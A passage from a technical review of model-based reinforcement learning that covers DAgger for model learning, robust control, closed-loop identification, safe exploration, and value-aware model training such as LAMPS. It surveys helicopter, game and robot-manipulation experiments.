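For hovering, Ross and Bagnell also tried a policy gradient method, which uses no dynamics model. It estimates from sampled costs how a small change to a linear controller would affect performance, and adjusts the controller accordingly. With 100 samples per round, the estimates were so noisy that the controller improved only slightly. With 500 per round, the average total cost was still about 15,000 after 100 rounds.

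In the funnel test, the controller planned from the initial model could not fly the manoeuvre. DAgger for model learning beat Batch with each of the three choices of $\nu$, and it again did well with all of them. Abbeel's algorithm improved only slightly.

The tests covered two manoeuvres in one simulator, so they are modest evidence that the method would be useful on other machines. The training runs were also gentler than real flights would be. In the hover tests, Ross and Bagnell stopped a training run when the combined size of the state offset and the control change exceeded 5, because they reasoned that the helicopter would need rescuing at that point. A simulator can be reset, but a real helicopter would need a pilot or a backup controller to take over.

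### Robust control

A guarantee that holds for a wrong model class might sound like robust control, but control engineers use that term for something else. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, a review of the field's first 15 years, gives the standard definition. The engineer has a set $\mathcal D$ of possible systems, the uncertainty set, and assumes that the real one is in it. The controller must stabilize every system in the set, meaning roughly that it keeps the state from growing without limit. Among such controllers, the engineer wants the one with the best worst case:

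$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\; \max_{G \in \mathcal D}\; J(G, C)$$

In the one-gain example, suppose the engineer knows only that the gain $b$ is always between 0.5 and 1. The controller $u = -kx$ turns an offset $x$ into $(1 - bk)x$. Choosing $k = 4/3$ gives the best worst case, with at most a third of the offset left after each step, even if the gain changes along the way. The controller therefore always brings the system to the target, although no single value of $b$ describes it.

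Ross and Bagnell's theorem does not guarantee stability. It bounds an expected discounted cost, and a controller can minimise that cost without stabilising the system. Take a system $x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t$ with cost $x^2 + 1000u^2$ and discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal controller is about $u = -0.027x$, so $x$ still grows by about 2.3% per step. Strong inputs add heavily to the cost, while discounting gives little weight to growth far in the future. A perfect model would not help, because this controller is already optimal for the true system. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal controller does stabilise the system.

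The averaging can also hide failures. The theorem assumes the cost per step is bounded, so a crash can add only a limited amount. If costs are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, and one of 100 policies fails as badly as possible, it adds at most 0.1 to the mixture's expected cost.

### Coarse identification

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, combined learning from data with robust control. Their method, Coarse-ID control, has three steps:

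1. Fit a linear model $(\hat A, \hat B)$ by least squares to runs with random inputs.
2. Bound the errors in the two matrices by $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$. A statistical theorem can supply the bounds, or the engineer can use the bootstrap: simulate new data from the fitted model, refit, and see how much the estimates vary.
3. Find a controller with a low worst-case cost over all systems within those bounds.

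The exact worst-case problem is hard to solve, so the third step uses a more cautious version that a computer can solve efficiently. If the errors are small enough, the resulting controller stabilizes the true system, and its cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most

$$5\,(\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B \lVert K_\star\rVert)\,\Gamma$$

where $K_\star$ is the optimal controller and $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the optimally controlled system amplifies disturbances. The bound holds when the expression without the factor 5 is at most 1/5. A value of 0.02, for example, means a cost at most 10% above the optimum. The estimation errors shrink like $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of runs $N$.

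Dean and colleagues also simulated a slightly unstable system with three state variables. With a model fitted to 60 runs of six steps each, planning as if the model were exact gave a stabilizing controller in only about 80 of 100 repetitions, and gave no warning when it failed. The robust method reports that it has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, but the ordinary controller often performed better when it worked. Mania (2020) explains why in a doctoral thesis, *The sample complexity of simple reinforcement learning*. For small errors, the performance loss from treating the model as exact grows with the square of the estimation error, while the robust method's loss grows in proportion to the error. However, the robust method tolerates larger errors.

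DAgger for model learning treats its fitted model as exact in every round, an approach called certainty equivalence, so it can produce unstable controllers just as a one-shot design can. Unlike a one-shot design, it then collects data from the failing runs and refits the model. This often helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the next controller will be stable.

Coarse-ID control's own weakness is that it assumes a linear system. Recht, one of its inventors, writes in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the guarantee holds as long as the true system's behaviour lies in the estimated uncertainty set. The bounds in step 2 cover only the error from limited data. If the system is not linear, more data shrink the set around the best linear fit and can leave the true system outside it. In the one-gain example, more data from near the target would keep narrowing the interval around $b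 = 1$, with 0.5 far outside.

The third step assumes less. Dean and colleagues point out that it uses only the size of the model's errors, which need not be linear or stay the same from step to step. An engineer with a reliable bound on how far a mildly nonlinear system deviates from the model could still use this step, much as the controller with $k = 4/3$ copes with a changing gain. But such a bound is hard to get from data when the model class is wrong.

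*Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) examines how a wrong model class affects the regret of a learner that keeps updating a linear controller. The misspecification adds a regret term that grows linearly with time, equivalent to a constant extra cost per step. Like the modelling error in Ross and Bagnell's bound, this term shrinks as the misspecification does.

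### The control literature of the 1990s

Control engineers had been working on the link between data collection and controller design since about 1990, under the name identification for control. They had come to see identification as a search for a useful approximation, whose quality depends on the controller that will use it. Gevers gives the example of a system whose output settles at 1 under a constant input of 1, and a model whose output grows forever under the same input. The model's prediction for that input is absurd, but the two behave almost identically under strong feedback. With a feedback gain of 100 and a target of 1, the system's output settles at 0.99 and the model's at 1.

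The data should therefore come from conditions like those in which the new controller will operate, but the engineer needs a model before that controller can exist. To solve this, several research groups in the early 1990s independently turned engineers' habit of refitting models into a method called closed-loop identification, which collects all new data while the current controller runs. Process industries adopted it quickly, partly because their plants already produced closed-loop data constantly. In practice, most of the improvement came after the first closed-loop fit.

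Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, proved that closed-loop identification has an advantage for certain types of controller. For one type, minimum-variance control, the best controller to run during data collection is the ideal controller the engineer is trying to find. Ross and Bagnell likewise recommend a $\nu$ close to the distribution of a near-optimal policy. Since the ideal controller is unknown, Hjalmarsson and colleagues proposed running part of the experiment in open loop, designing a provisional controller, and using it for the rest. With enough data, this beats a fully open-loop experiment. But the proof assumes that the true system is in the model class, and its smoothness conditions generally fail for LQG control, the version of LQR for systems whose state the controller cannot fully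 observe.

The choice of data also affects robust control, because it determines the shape of the uncertainty set. Gevers describes a simulated system that stays stable for feedback gains up to 2.2. With 1,000 open-loop measurements, the largest gain that stabilized every model in the 95% confidence set was 1.36 on average. With 1,000 closed-loop measurements and the same output variance, it was 2.04, so an engineer could safely use stronger feedback.

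When the model class was wrong, the 1990s loops had no guarantee like Theorem 4.1. They could fail to converge, and they generally did not reach the lowest control cost available within the class. Ross and Bagnell's analysis does not require convergence, because a no-regret bound limits the average loss even if the models keep changing. But as the ledge example showed, it does not guarantee the lowest control cost within the class.

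Recent theory supports the emphasis on choosing data for the task. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the extra cost of any method that learns a linear controller from a fixed dataset. The bound is high when the cost is sensitive to parameters that the data contain little information about. Partial observation makes this worse, because LQG controllers can be arbitrarily fragile, while LQR with full observation has some built-in robustness. The delayed hover test also hides part of the system from the controller, so DAgger's success there need not carry over to other partly observed systems.

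### Safety while the data come in

DAgger for model learning has to run its early policies on the real system, even when they are poor. In the longer hover test, about half of the 10,000 transitions came from learned policies. If each came from a separate run, as in the algorithm's formal version, that means about 5,000 flights, and the theorem does not bound how many of them end in a crash.

Safe learning methods restrict which policies the learner may try. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which a policy respects the system's constraints and ends in a known safe set. One condition is that the true dynamics are among the models the learner still considers possible. This is realizability again, applied to a set of models instead of a single one.

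A wrong set need not be dangerous, however. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the system stays safe if the worst outcome the set predicts is always at least as unsafe as what really happens. The learner then gives up some actions that would have been safe. The danger comes from optimistic errors, the same kind that a planner exploits in Batch.

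Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, try to bound a learned model's errors outside its training data. They use conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from the errors observed on separate calibration data, including any caused by a wrong model class. They reweight the calibration data to account for the shift to new states, and a robust planner then keeps all possible trajectories within the constraints. In tests on a 4-state car model and a 12-state quadcopter model, this was safer than planning with a fixed error bound or none, especially outside the training data. How reliable the bounds are still depends on how much data lie near the planned path, so the method only reduces the coverage problem.

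## Weak points of the method and later repairs

The planning error in Theorem 4.1 doesn't shrink as the learner collects more data. Talvitie showed in 2015 that DAgger for model learning can perform badly with a suboptimal planner.

### A planner that looks one move ahead

Talvitie studied a planner called one-ply Monte Carlo. For each action available in the current state, it simulates several runs ("rollouts") in the learned model. Each rollout takes that action and then follows a fixed rollout policy, often a uniformly random one. The planner picks the action with the best average result, so it improves on the rollout policy by only one decision at a time.

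The test problem is a video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship moves along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point and each hit adds 10, with 10 more for hitting the column of the target's bullseye.

DAgger for model learning trains its model on the states that $\nu$ and the executed policies visit, but this planner uses the model to predict what happens under a random rollout policy. Random moves and shots can soon lead to screens that neither an expert nor the executed policy would reach, and the model has had little training on them. Talvitie's variant, DAgger-MC, collects data for those predictions. Half of its training runs start from states the current policy visits, and most of the rest start from $\nu$ or one step after it. The runs then follow the rollout policy in the real system.

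In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2017) compared DAgger for model learning with DAgger-MC over 50 trials, with 500 training rollouts per round and an optimal policy supplying $\nu$. At each move the planner simulated 50 random rollouts of 15 steps. Although the model class contained a perfect model of the game, DAgger for model learning did poorly, while DAgger-MC did well.

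The guarantee for DAgger-MC is much weaker than this result. It replaces the planning error with a term that includes $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gain, over all states, from changing one action of the rollout policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a gain of 0.5 in a single state makes this term at least 10, which is the highest return any policy can achieve. The bound is therefore uninformative for most random rollout policies.

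Planner quality is still a problem for world models, as learned dynamics models that work with images or video are usually called. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a planner that improves a sequence of actions by gradient descent through the model. They retrained the model on the planner's own action sequences, using a simulator to supply the states that actually followed. They also tried adversarial training, which changes the training inputs slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The table compares success rates on three simulated tasks with those of the cross-entropy method, a slower planner that samples many action sequences.

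| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After retraining on the planner's runs | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy planner, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing an object) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall (navigation) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze (navigation) | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Retraining helped on only one task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the planner getting stuck in poor local optima, which adversarial training smooths away but extra data do not. They cite the imitation-learning algorithm DAgger but not the 2012 paper, whose procedure is closer to theirs. Their algorithm fine-tunes on the planner's runs without reserving a share for expert data, so this result isn't a direct test of Ross and Bagnell's method.

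### Errors that feed on themselves

DAgger-MC still trains its model on single steps from real states, but a planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one. After one mistake, the input may be a state that never occurs in reality, and the next prediction is likely to be worse.

A small flaw in the model can lead to much larger errors. In a second version of Shooter, the bullseyes move back and forth across the targets. The model predicts each pixel from the current screen alone, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the middle of its target is heading, so the best one-step prediction gives each side a probability of one half. Since the model samples the pixels independently, a quarter of its simulated screens have two bullseyes on that target and another quarter have none. Such screens did not appear in training, so the model makes further errors, and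 whole targets tend to vanish within a few steps. Talvitie found that the model with the lowest possible one-step error was essentially useless for planning, although its only initial flaw concerned the bonus points.

Data as Demonstrator, which Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell published in 2015, trains a model to recover from its own errors. Suppose a recorded run passes through the states 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the model predicts 5 as the successor of 8. In a longer simulation, the model's next input would be 5, so the method adds the example "5 is followed by 2" to the training data to bring the simulation back to the recorded run. It then repeatedly refits the model and simulates again. This is DAgger for imitation learning with the recorded run as the expert, and it needs no new runs of the real system.

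The 2015 work covered time series without control inputs. In 2016 Venkatraman and colleagues extended the method to controlled systems and used the resulting models with LQR, iLQR and open-loop control, in simulation and on physical robots.

The added examples are deliberately wrong about the real system, which in this case would go from 5 to 2.5. Such examples can help when no model in the class is right, but they can spoil a correct model of a random system. Talvitie gives the example of a coin that lands heads or tails once and then stays that way. In half of all paired runs, the real coin and the simulated coin land differently. The training data then contain examples in which tails turns into heads, and even a perfect model gets these wrong.

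Talvitie's own algorithm, Hallucinated DAgger-MC, therefore assumes a deterministic system. It also needs a rollout policy that ignores the state, such as a random one. It executes the same actions in the system and in the model, and trains the model to predict the real next state from the simulated current one. Under these assumptions, the error on simulated inputs gives a bound on value errors at least as tight as the bound from ordinary one-step error. The results in Shooter were:

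| Method | Fixed bullseyes (perfect model available) | Moving bullseyes (no perfect model) |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger for model learning | Poor | Poor |
| DAgger-MC | Good | Poor |
| Hallucinated DAgger-MC | Worse than DAgger-MC | Good |

The guarantee also requires a separate model for each simulated step, which means 14 models for rollouts of 15 steps. With a single model, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even though a perfect model was available. When a target is missing from the simulated screen but present on the real one, the training example teaches the model that targets can appear from nowhere. The model then produces even stranger screens in the next round. Short training rollouts worked better, but there is no theory for choosing their length.

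Training on simulated runs continues in current world models, though the benefit can depend on the planner. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) applies it to the decoder, the part that turns internal states back into observations. The paper reports four comparisons with a planner that reset the model's memory at every planning step, which training had not done. Removing the reset raised the return by 9.0 to 18.1 points for models with standard training, but by only 1.8 to 12.8 points for models with the new training. The new training made the models more robust to the reset, but without the reset the two kinds performed equally well.

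### Which errors matter for control

The ledge example showed that the most accurate model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one. This problem is called objective mismatch, because the model is trained to minimise prediction error rather than to produce a good policy.

Vemula and colleagues illustrate this weakness with two models (the numbers here are only examples). Every run starts in state A, where one action leads to B and the other to C. State B has a cost of 1, and every other state has a cost of 0.01. The controller's actions after A don't affect the later costs. The "bad" model swaps the results of the two actions at A but is right everywhere else. The "good" model is right at A and wrong afterwards, but only confuses states with equal costs.

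| Model | Wrong predictions in a three-step run | Error in the predicted value of the state after A | Cost of the state that the planner's choice really leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Good | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |

The bad model has lower prediction error than the good one on any complete run, so collecting more runs can't help. In an experiment with 10 random seeds on a similar problem, DAgger for model learning ended up always choosing the bad model. A method that compared the values of the predicted and observed next states chose the good model more often.

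The 2012 analysis can't use values this way, because its decomposition includes $\hat V^{\pi'}$, the value of the comparison policy in the learned model. The learner doesn't know $\pi'$, so the analysis uses a worst-case bound based on prediction error. Vemula and colleagues found a decomposition that needs only the learned policy's value:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_{\pi'}}\big[\hat V^{\hat\pi}(s)-\hat Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\hat\pi}}[\delta_{\hat\pi}]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\pi'}}[\delta_{\hat\pi}]\Big)$$

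Here $\hat Q^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$ is the cost in the model of taking action $a$ once and then following $\hat\pi$. The first expectation is the disadvantage, which is how much worse $\hat\pi$ does in the model than taking the comparison policy's action once and then following $\hat\pi$, averaged over the states that $\pi'$ visits. The other two expectations are the model's one-step value errors $\delta$ along the paths of the two policies.

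### LAMPS and LAMPS-MM

Vemula and colleagues built two algorithms on this result. One of them, LAMPS (Lazy Model-based Policy Search), fits its model as the 2012 method does but plans less thoroughly. It looks for a policy that no single change of action would improve much, and checks this only at states drawn from $\nu$. Full planning must consider the states its own policy would visit, which change whenever the policy does. This can take computation exponential in the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, while LAMPS takes polynomial computation.

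LAMPS-MM (MM stands for moment matching) also changes how the model is fitted. For each observed transition, it compares the value of the real next state with the average value of the next states the model predicts. Both values are computed for the current policy in the current model.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Vemula and colleagues compare the bounds as follows:

| Algorithm | Planning term | Model term |
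|---|---|---|
| DAgger for model learning | $\epsilon_{\text{oc}}$ | $\frac{c'\max(V',\hat V)}{1-\gamma}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{KL}}}+1/\sqrt N\big)$ |
| LAMPS | $c'\epsilon_{\text{po}}$ | $\frac{c'\hat V}{1-\gamma}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{KL}}}+1/\sqrt N\big)$ |
| LAMPS-MM | $c'\epsilon_{\text{po}}$ | $\frac{c'}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_{\text{mm}}+1/\sqrt N\big)$ |

$\hat V$ is the learned policy's largest total cost from any state in the learned model, and $V'$ is the same quantity for the comparison policy. $\epsilon_{\text{KL}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{mm}}$ are the smallest errors that any model in the class achieves on the two losses. If $V'$ is 10 and $\hat V$ is 2, LAMPS's model term is a fifth of the 2012 paper's. LAMPS-MM's model term has neither factor, but $\epsilon_{\text{mm}}$ is itself a difference in value and can also be large.

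In exchange, the coverage coefficient $c'$ now multiplies the planning term too. Small disadvantages also add up over a run, so $\epsilon_{\text{po}}$ has to include a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c' = 2$, an average disadvantage of 0.05 per step under $\nu$ can add 1 to the total cost.

LAMPS-MM's loss has a further problem when the system is random. It averages the absolute difference between the model's predicted value and the value of each observed next state, which favours predicting the median value instead of the mean. In the ledge example, staying leads back to the ledge with probability 0.9 and to the pit with probability 0.1. Suppose the current model has no falls, which gives the ledge a value of 0 and the pit a value of 10. A candidate with the correct probabilities then predicts an average value of 1 and has an expected loss of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times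 9 = 1.8$, while the model without falls predicts 0 and has an expected loss of only 1. Squaring the differences gives the correct model the lower loss, 9 against 10.

Other value-aware losses have related defects. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker and colleagues (2025) showed that a family of these losses, including the one used by DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, doesn't always recover the correct model and value function as normally used. They also proposed corrections.

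### How the lazy methods performed

Vemula and colleagues first compared LAMPS with the 2012 method on helicopter hovering, with 10 seeds and 100 new samples per round. LAMPS needed only one LQR calculation per round, around the desired trajectory, while the 2012 method ran iLQR until it converged. LAMPS found a better policy from the same amount of data and used far less computation. The model class in this test consisted of the simulator's own equations with unknown physical parameters. The test therefore doesn't show how LAMPS performs when the model class doesn't contain the true dynamics, as was the case with the linear models of 2012.

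The test of LAMPS-MM on a linear system, again with 10 seeds and 100 samples per round, did use a model class that excluded the true dynamics. The true dynamics multiplied the state by 0.5 and 1.5 in alternate steps, while each model had to use the same matrix at every step. The cost function penalized the control input at all 100 steps but the state only at the end. LAMPS-MM learned a good controller quickly, while the 2012 method approached the expert's performance slowly. The task suits a value-aware loss very well. Without any control, the state shrinks by a quarter every two steps and ends at less than a millionth of its initial size, so a model only has to predict that the final state will be small.

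For larger problems, Vemula and colleagues started from MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization), a 2019 method that fits an ensemble of neural networks and trains a policy on short simulated runs branching off from real states. They tested three versions on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 5 seeds per task:

- MBPO, which started with 10,000 random samples
- MBPO with half of its model-training data drawn from an offline dataset, as in the 2012 recipe
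- LAMPS, which used the same mixture for the model and only the offline data's states for improving the policy

The offline dataset had 10,000 samples for most tasks; for the humanoid, the paper gives both 50,000 and 10,000. Adding this data to MBPO improved results for the same number of real steps. Some of this gain may come from the offline data being better than random samples. LAMPS did better still on all four main tasks, especially the humanoid, the hardest of them. It also matched or beat MBPO with the offline data when the latter had twice the computation.

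On a fifth task, HalfCheetah, LAMPS at first did worse than MBPO with offline data but later caught up. Vemula and colleagues suspect that the exploration data were poor, which would fit the extra $c'$ in LAMPS's bound. In a maze where rewards were rare, LAMPS did clearly better with both 10,000 and 50,000 exploration samples (5 seeds). Its policy updates stayed close to the exploration data, which included a few expert runs.

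These experiments support LAMPS more strongly than they support LAMPS-MM, which Vemula and colleagues tested only on the two-model problem and the linear system. The LAMPS-MM loss requires the value of the current policy in the learned model, which can only be approximated in large problems.

Objective mismatch remains a problem for current world models. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) finds that improvements in planning correlate more closely with a decision-based measure than with prediction error. Combining training checkpoints to improve that measure worked better than using the same computation on a single model.

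### World models trained on mixed data

The clearest recent descendant of the 2012 method is SAILOR, a robot-learning system presented in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025). SAILOR trains a world model on expert demonstrations mixed with the learner's own runs, an approach for which the paper cites Ross and Bagnell. It also learns a reward function, and it uses both models to search for corrections to the actions of an imitation policy. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR consistently outperformed imitation policies trained on the same demonstrations, and giving those policies 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations did not close the gap. Jain and colleagues found that an initial phase of mixed training, continued training on mixed data, and periodic copying of the search results into the policy were all critical.

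*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a loop that resembles the 2012 method but attributes the idea to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1991 architecture for combining learning and planning. The loop runs the planner in the real environment, mixes the planner's failures into the training data, fine-tunes the model and retrains the planner.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) presents CURE, which checks whether the existing data are good enough before collecting more. If the data contain a few examples of the actions the planner prefers, CURE can give those examples more weight in training, a step from the group's earlier work. If there are almost none, it collects new ones. The check relies on a bound that, like the 2012 bound, multiplies the model's error by a measure of coverage. CURE's measure is an average over the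 data rather than the largest ratio, so a single rare action has less influence. In a simulated block-pushing task, decisions that passed the check fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for the others. However, CURE chooses one action for a whole video, so it does not have to deal with early decisions changing which states come later.

A learner may fail to learn from the right data even when they are available. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies world models that a language model writes as program code. Its repair procedure follows the imitation-learning version of DAgger and supplies correct answers for the states that the current policy visits. These answers included examples that revealed a rare rule of the game, but the language model still failed to infer the rule. Theorem 4.1 assumes a no-regret learner, and a language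 model that writes code is not guaranteed to be one.
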